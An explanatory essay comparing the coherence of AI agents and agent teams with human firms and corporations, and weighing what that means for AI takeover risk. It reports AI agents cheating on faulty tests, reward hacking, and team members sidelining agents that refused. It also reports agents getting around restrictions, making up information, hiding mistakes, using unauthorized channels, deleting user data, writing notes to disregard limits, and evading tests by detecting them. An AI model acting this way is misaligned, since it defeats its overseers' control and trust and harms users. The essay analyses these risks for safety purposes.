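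Misconduct spreads among people too. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) studied American financial advisers whose firms merged. Dishonest people may choose to work together, so finding them at the same firm doesn't show that one influenced another. But a merger gives advisers colleagues they didn't choose, and only in cities where both firms have a branch. The study could therefore compare advisers from the same firm. Those who gained colleagues with a record of fraud became more likely to commit fraud themselves.

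Still, only 1.14% of advisers in the merged firms committed fraud over three years. Even if dishonest colleagues had made fraud ten times as likely, almost nine in ten advisers would have had no recorded fraud. In Vaid's teams, nearly every agent copied a cheat that had been accepted. This shows how quickly a group of copies can go from mostly honest to mostly cheating. It doesn't show that agents are that much more corruptible than advisers, because tricking a faulty test is much less serious than cheating a customer, and the record suggested that nobody minded.

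### When colleagues can ignore a refusal

Firms contain mistakes partly by dividing work into nearly independent units. Dividing work among AI agents can have the opposite effect, because an agent with a narrow task may forget a limit that applies to the whole job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten tasks, a simulated consulting firm had to advise a client whose goals conflicted with ethical principles. In two others, a software team had to build a product such as a news recommendation system, where misinformation attracted more readers.

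Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than single agents but followed Anthropic's ethical principles less closely. When some agents refused to help, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Their refusals did not stop the work the way a veto by Ruth or Sam stops a change to the café they own, where neither can make the change alone.

Single agents refused more often than teams, which earned them perfect ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. On a scale from 1 to 7, proposals for selling painkillers scored 5.16 when a single agent wrote them and 3.42 when a team did. Another model gave these scores, though human raters also found a gap. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out such conflicts, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety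 Incidents* similarly concludes from real cases that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. In one of those cases, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

Whether such a team is more coherent than a single agent depends on which goals we count. The team was more effective at pursuing profit, but worse at pursuing it within the limits its developers wanted.

### Agents running a shop

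Agents have also run small businesses, which tests whether they can pursue one goal over time. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent operates a simulated vending machine. Each step is simple, but the agents often did worse as time went on. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and another in which several agents compete. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), some models now build up substantial wealth over the simulated year.

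Anthropic reports that Claudius, the agent that ran a real shop in its office, at first sold tungsten cubes far below cost and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The shop did much better in the second phase, when it had newer models, stricter procedures and a manager. The Decoder reports that giveaways fell by half.

Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so, as IntuitionLabs points out, nobody can tell how much each contributed. A struggling human firm might also try a manager and new rules, but that doesn't show that they caused the improvement here. Four shops could have separated the main explanations: one with the old model and old procedures, one with only the model new, one with only the procedures new, and one with both new.

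The simulated businesses provide some evidence that better models matter by themselves. In the online stores that Fan and colleagues set up, all 18 models had the same tools and suppliers but earned very different amounts. Procedures probably helped Claudius as well, because even a very clever shopkeeper can't know what a supplier charges without looking it up. The manager's contribution is the most doubtful, since refunds rose after it was introduced and a manager built from a similar model may share the shopkeeper's weakness for friendly customers.

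### What an employee has to lose

During the second phase, Claudius proposed hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A human shopkeeper who did this could lose her job or end up in court. Claudius had no salary or savings to lose, and any penalty would have fallen on people or companies.

What employees do at work can affect their careers for years. American financial advisers must register with an industry regulator, which gives each a number they keep when they change employers. Customers can look up an adviser's record, and firms that hire many people from disciplined firms face extra rules. An agent's owner also has something to lose, but isn't present for most of the agent's decisions. Anthropic warns that existing institutions assume people can supervise events at human speed, and the fake proofs in the DeepMind study spread before many managers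 would have answered an email.

Employees also bring judgment that their employer didn't give them. A bookkeeper may refuse to sign false accounts because of her religion, her professional training or a scandal at her last job. Agents can refuse too, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it wouldn't cheat on the faulty test. But if a model fails to recognize that something is wrong, a thousand copies of it will probably fail too, while a thousand employees are more likely to include someone who objects because their backgrounds differ.

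Liability fails to deter a lot of misconduct. Dimmock and colleagues count about 50,000 cases of fraud by financial advisers over two decades, even though the industry has registration and public records. Personal stakes can also make a firm less coherent, as when the executives in Thaler's story turned down good investments because they feared losing their jobs.

### Why agent organizations could be more coherent

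An agent wouldn't have to turn down those investments to protect its career. More generally, much of the inconsistency in human firms comes from members who want different things, and a company could give all its agents the same goal. Three copies with the same ranking of projects can't produce a Condorcet cycle, however often they vote. (A model that uses several rankings could still produce one.)

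Copies of an agent tend to make correlated errors, which makes them poor at correcting each other but also makes their decisions more uniform. If two independent underwriters typically differ by 55%, two equally accurate ones whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 will typically differ by about 17%, because the gap is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Clients would get similar quotes whichever copy handled their file. The quotes would be no more accurate on average, and the insurer might undercharge every client with a certain kind of risk, but it would at least have a single pricing policy to correct.

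Finding that error would be easier too. Two human underwriters rarely price the same case, but an owner of agents can have 50 copies price one case within minutes and read everything they wrote as they decided. Good procedures would also be easier to keep. The Indian textile plants often lost theirs when a manager left, but a company can copy an agent that follows a good procedure, along with its notes.

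These advantages depend on how the owner sets up the organization. If one agent is instructed to maximize sales and another to minimize costs, the company will recreate the conflict between its departments. Complete records can also preserve bad habits. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so losing most of the record helped in that case. Vaid suggests accepting a program only after it passes hidden tests. A human firm can't delete what its employees have seen, but agents' records can be edited, and Vaid recommends studying whether deleting rejected cheats from them would stop the cheats from spreading.

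## Whether a capable but incoherent agent is less dangerous

Sohl-Dickstein asked whether smarter machines are less coherent because he wanted to know what kind of danger they pose. In a scenario that worries many AI researchers, the owner of a paperclip company tells a very powerful machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth with factories. Sohl-Dickstein thinks only a "supercoherent" machine, one much more coherent than any person or human institution, would do this. If smarter machines are less coherent, most of their failures won't serve any consistent goal, and the harm will look more like industrial accidents or misinformation. For example, an AI running a nuclear power plant might get distracted by French poetry and let the plant melt down.

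He doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He considers several other disasters at least as plausible as the paperclip scenario, including a world war in which all sides use AI to kill each other's civilians. Industrial accidents can also kill thousands of people, as a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal did in 1984. Unlike a gas leak, though, the paperclip machine would keep pursuing its goal until somebody stopped it.

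The work of Graham and colleagues makes it doubtful that larger models are less coherent. But even if smarter machines are less coherent, they aren't necessarily less dangerous.

### People and amoebas

The pseudonymous writer gwern replied to Sohl-Dickstein with a parody in which amoebas worry that a human told to maximize food production will kill them with soap and bleach and cover the Earth with crops. A survey then finds that smarter creatures are less coherent, so the amoebas conclude that humans probably won't be much of a threat. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM considers the parody a sufficient refutation.

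People kill amoebas whenever they clean a kitchen. This takes only a few minutes of coherence, so someone who breaks her diet and forgets her sister's birthday can still do it by pouring bleach down the sink.

The parody is a little unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who never said that incoherent agents are harmless. He could reply that the bleach is the kind of accident he predicts. But when one side is much more powerful than the other, as humans are compared with amoebas, its accidents and side effects can be as deadly as its plans.

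Side effects can wipe out a species. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. Hunters wanted pigeons to sell and farmers wanted land, but nobody planned the extinction. Each hunter or farmer needed only enough coherence to run a small business.

Gwern suggests that Sohl-Dickstein could defend the weaker claim that an incoherent agent is less dangerous than we would expect from its power alone. That seems likely, but it helps only if we know how much less dangerous the agent is.

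### How fast coherence would have to fall

Sohl-Dickstein's formula for an agent's effectiveness multiplies its total capability by the share it applies coherently. By this formula, an agent that coherently applies half of a capability of 100 is more than five times as effective as one that applies 90% of a capability of 10.

The two agents would be equally effective if the more capable agent's share fell to 9%. In general, a tenfold increase in capability raises effectiveness unless the share falls to a tenth or less of its previous value. The table continues the example by assuming that each tenfold increase in capability reduces the share to five ninths of its previous value.

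| Total capability | Share applied coherently | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 28% | 278 | 722 |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and Sohl-Dickstein's survey can't provide them because its raters only ranked entities by coherence, which doesn't show how much less coherent one is than another. He thinks researchers can and should measure effective capability by experiment.

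An agent may also be dangerous when it isn't pursuing its goal, for example if it controls a power plant. In the table, the agent with a capability of 100 has over five times as much capability directed at its goal as the first agent, and 50 times as much that isn't directed at anything in particular. The danger from pursuing the goal and the danger from undirected actions can therefore grow together.

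Developers and customers also care more about effective capability, the product of capability and coherence, than about either factor alone. They want finished tasks, and wasted capability doesn't help with that. Companies will therefore tend to use agents with high effective capability, even if some of them are fairly incoherent.

However, multiplying the two numbers is too generous to incoherent agents when every step of a plan has to succeed. Suppose that the share is also the chance that an agent does the right thing at any given step. For a plan with 20 steps, the chance of getting through all of them is

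$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.5^{20}\approx 0.000001$$

The first agent succeeds about one time in eight and the second about one time in a million. An agent that can notice a bad step and redo it, like a model with a proof checker, avoids most of this drop in success. But someone secretly plotting against a government may not get a second chance after a mistake, because the mistake could reveal the plot. This risk of exposure seems to be the best reason to think incoherence would protect us from a takeover.

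### Enough coherence to do harm

Taking over may still require much less than supercoherence. Sohl-Dickstein's raters considered the US Congress one of the least coherent organizations on their list. But Jakub thinks that if Congress were given the power to achieve almost anything it wants, it would pursue instrumental subgoals, which are steps that help with almost any goal, such as gaining money or influence.

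An agent that keeps changing its goals can still make steady progress on steps that help with all of them. The company with three successive chief executives wastes its new textile factory when the next executive cuts the textile business. But all three want more money and fewer competitors, so the company can still become richer and more dominant even if they disagree about how to use its power.

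Jakub also quotes Lauro Langosco, who thinks we should ask how much influence a system has on its environment, not whether it is a hot mess. Too much influence would kill us if the system directed it at an outcome we couldn't choose. Influence is the right thing to emphasize, but coherence still matters because it affects how much influence an agent can gain.

Sohl-Dickstein may not disagree much. According to Jakub, he later said on Twitter that losing control of a collection of hot messes was worryingly plausible. He is mainly sceptical about a single machine that pursues one wrong goal with superhuman consistency.

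Hägele and colleagues also expect accidents more than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but they only compared separate tries. A thousand copies of an agent could each pick a different wrong goal at random and pursue it steadily for a year. They would do such different things that nearly all of their error could count as variance, even though each copy would behave like the paperclip machine.

### Warnings and errors that cancel out

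One advantage of incoherence is that it should give people earlier warning. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a supercoherent machine with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its interests conflicted with ours, while an incoherent machine's failures would be obvious throughout its development.

This works well for frequent errors. If an agent does something wild in 1% of its sessions, a developer who runs 300 test sessions has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

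$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

If an agent misbehaves in one session in a million, the developer needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, and users will probably find the problem first. But an agent that can distinguish tests from real use, and misbehaves only in real use, could pass any number of tests.

Jakub doubts that incoherence is always so obvious, and gives the image generator DALL-E 2 as an example. He also notes that a very clever, coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is. An agent's silly mistakes are therefore weak evidence that it has no hidden goal.

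The other advantage is that scattered errors don't add up the way steady ones do. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each pay one invoice and get it wrong by $1. If each copy is equally likely to pay too much or too little, the total will typically be wrong by about $100 (√10,000 × $1). If they all pay too little, it will be wrong by $10,000. Similarly, 10,000 agents that each go wrong in a different way are unlikely to seize anything together.

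Errors cancel out only if they are independent, and the errors of copies often aren't. Some damage also can't be offset by other errors. If each of a million agents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting its user's database, about ten users will lose their databases, and the other agents' errors won't restore them.

### Corporations as a test case

Corporations are already more capable than any individual, so we can use them to test these ideas without waiting for more powerful AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace takes a common argument for AI risk and replaces the machines with corporations. In this version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals differ from ours, and a company that cares only about revenue could be useful for a while and then harm society once it had enough power. If the argument about AI works,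 it seems we should also expect corporations to take control of the future and ruin it.

Corporations cause problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so Grace concludes that the original argument proves too much. She considers the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people, aren't smart enough or aren't coherent enough. But if one of these is why corporations won't end humanity, the argument about AI has to include that reason, and its supporters have to show that the reason doesn't also apply to AI.

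If corporations are fairly safe because they are incoherent, that supports Sohl-Dickstein's inference. One commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum version of Grace's article, partly takes this view of corporations, noting that employees' incentives often conflict, especially in large companies with many levels of management. But the commenter also thinks that the people in a corporation can usually stop it from doing anything too objectionable, which is a protection separate from incoherence.

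Companies have several such protections at once, and AI agents may not share them:

| What restrains companies | Does it restrain AI agents? |
|---|---|
| Employees want different things | less, if they are copies with the same instructions |
| Employees can refuse or report wrongdoing | only if the model recognizes the problem and others can't carry on without it |
| Outsiders have time to react | less, because agents can work much faster |
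| Courts can punish the company and its staff | they can punish the owner but not the agent |

Some of these protections were weak in the case of the East India Company, a British trading firm that took control of much of India from the 1750s onwards and had an army of more than 100,000 soldiers by the early 1800s. The company was quite incoherent. Its employees often traded for their own profit at its expense, and in 1772 it was so short of money that it had to ask the British government for help. None of this stopped it from ruling millions of people, who couldn't take it to court on equal terms or vote out its directors. But it still consisted of people and worked at the speed of sailing ships, and the more powerful British government took over its territory in 1858.

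This example makes incoherence look less important than outside control, but one example can't show which protection matters most. It also means corporations have a worse record than Grace's argument implies, though they are still far from ending humanity.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* raises another objection to her comparison. The largest risks should come from the most powerful organizations, and the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments often contradict themselves, yet they have fought two world wars and built thousands of nuclear weapons. Humanity has survived this so far, but it is hard to call governments too incoherent to be dangerous.

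### What recent incidents look like

AI agents have now misbehaved often enough for a rough comparison with both pictures. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October. In some of them, an agent got around a restriction or used something without permission to finish a task. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes others, in which agents made up information, wrote themselves notes about hiding mistakes, or used unauthorized channels to communicate.

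Few of these cases resemble an AI that gets distracted from its task by French poetry. In two of the four newest, the agent's written reasoning shows that it questioned whether its behavior was acceptable and then went ahead. These agents kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, which takes a fair amount of coherence. But in most cases the goal was apparently the assigned task, or a good grade for it, and nothing in the reports suggests that all the agents shared a secret plan.

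Other incidents look more like accidents. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes reports from several developers that the model deleted important data without permission. Deleting it would serve no obvious goal.

At the other extreme, one model in training wrote notes telling itself not to be subservient to people and to disregard its usual limits. These notes look more like evidence that the model had a goal of its own. The model did this 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. The notes don't show whether the model would have acted on them consistently.

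| Behavior | Picture it fits best |
|---|---|
| Deleting users' data for no clear reason | industrial accident |
| Breaking rules to finish a task | steady pursuit of a task or grade |
| Making up information that the instructions asked for | steady pursuit of a task or grade |
| Writing notes against obeying people | possibly a wrong goal of its own |

The middle two rows suggest that the choice between accidents and a paperclip machine leaves out an important possibility. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's training may have rewarded cheating. If a grading program fails to detect that an agent cheated, it gives the agent a good grade, which makes the agent more likely to cheat again. Errors learned this way can be consistent and affect many copies of the agent. Hägele and colleagues recognize this danger and think their results make it more important to study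 reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

The incidents also test the claim that incoherence gives early warning. The agents often left clear evidence in their reasoning, but this helps only if somebody reads it in time. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations.

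We can't use these cases to estimate how common each kind of failure is. OpenAI chooses what to publish under its own voluntary framework, and Fortune (2026) reports that no American law requires it to disclose such incidents. (The EU's AI Act does require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators.) A list of misaligned behavior may leave out many ordinary blunders, and an agent that hid its intentions well wouldn't appear on it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from several sources, warns that public descriptions often contain too little information to interpret.

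Developers could learn more by restarting an agent 1,000 times from the point just before it broke a rule. The error would be steady if the agent broke the rule in nearly every run, and scattered if it did so in only three. Developers would still have to read those three runs to the end, because an agent that rarely adopts a bad plan may carry it out coherently when it does.
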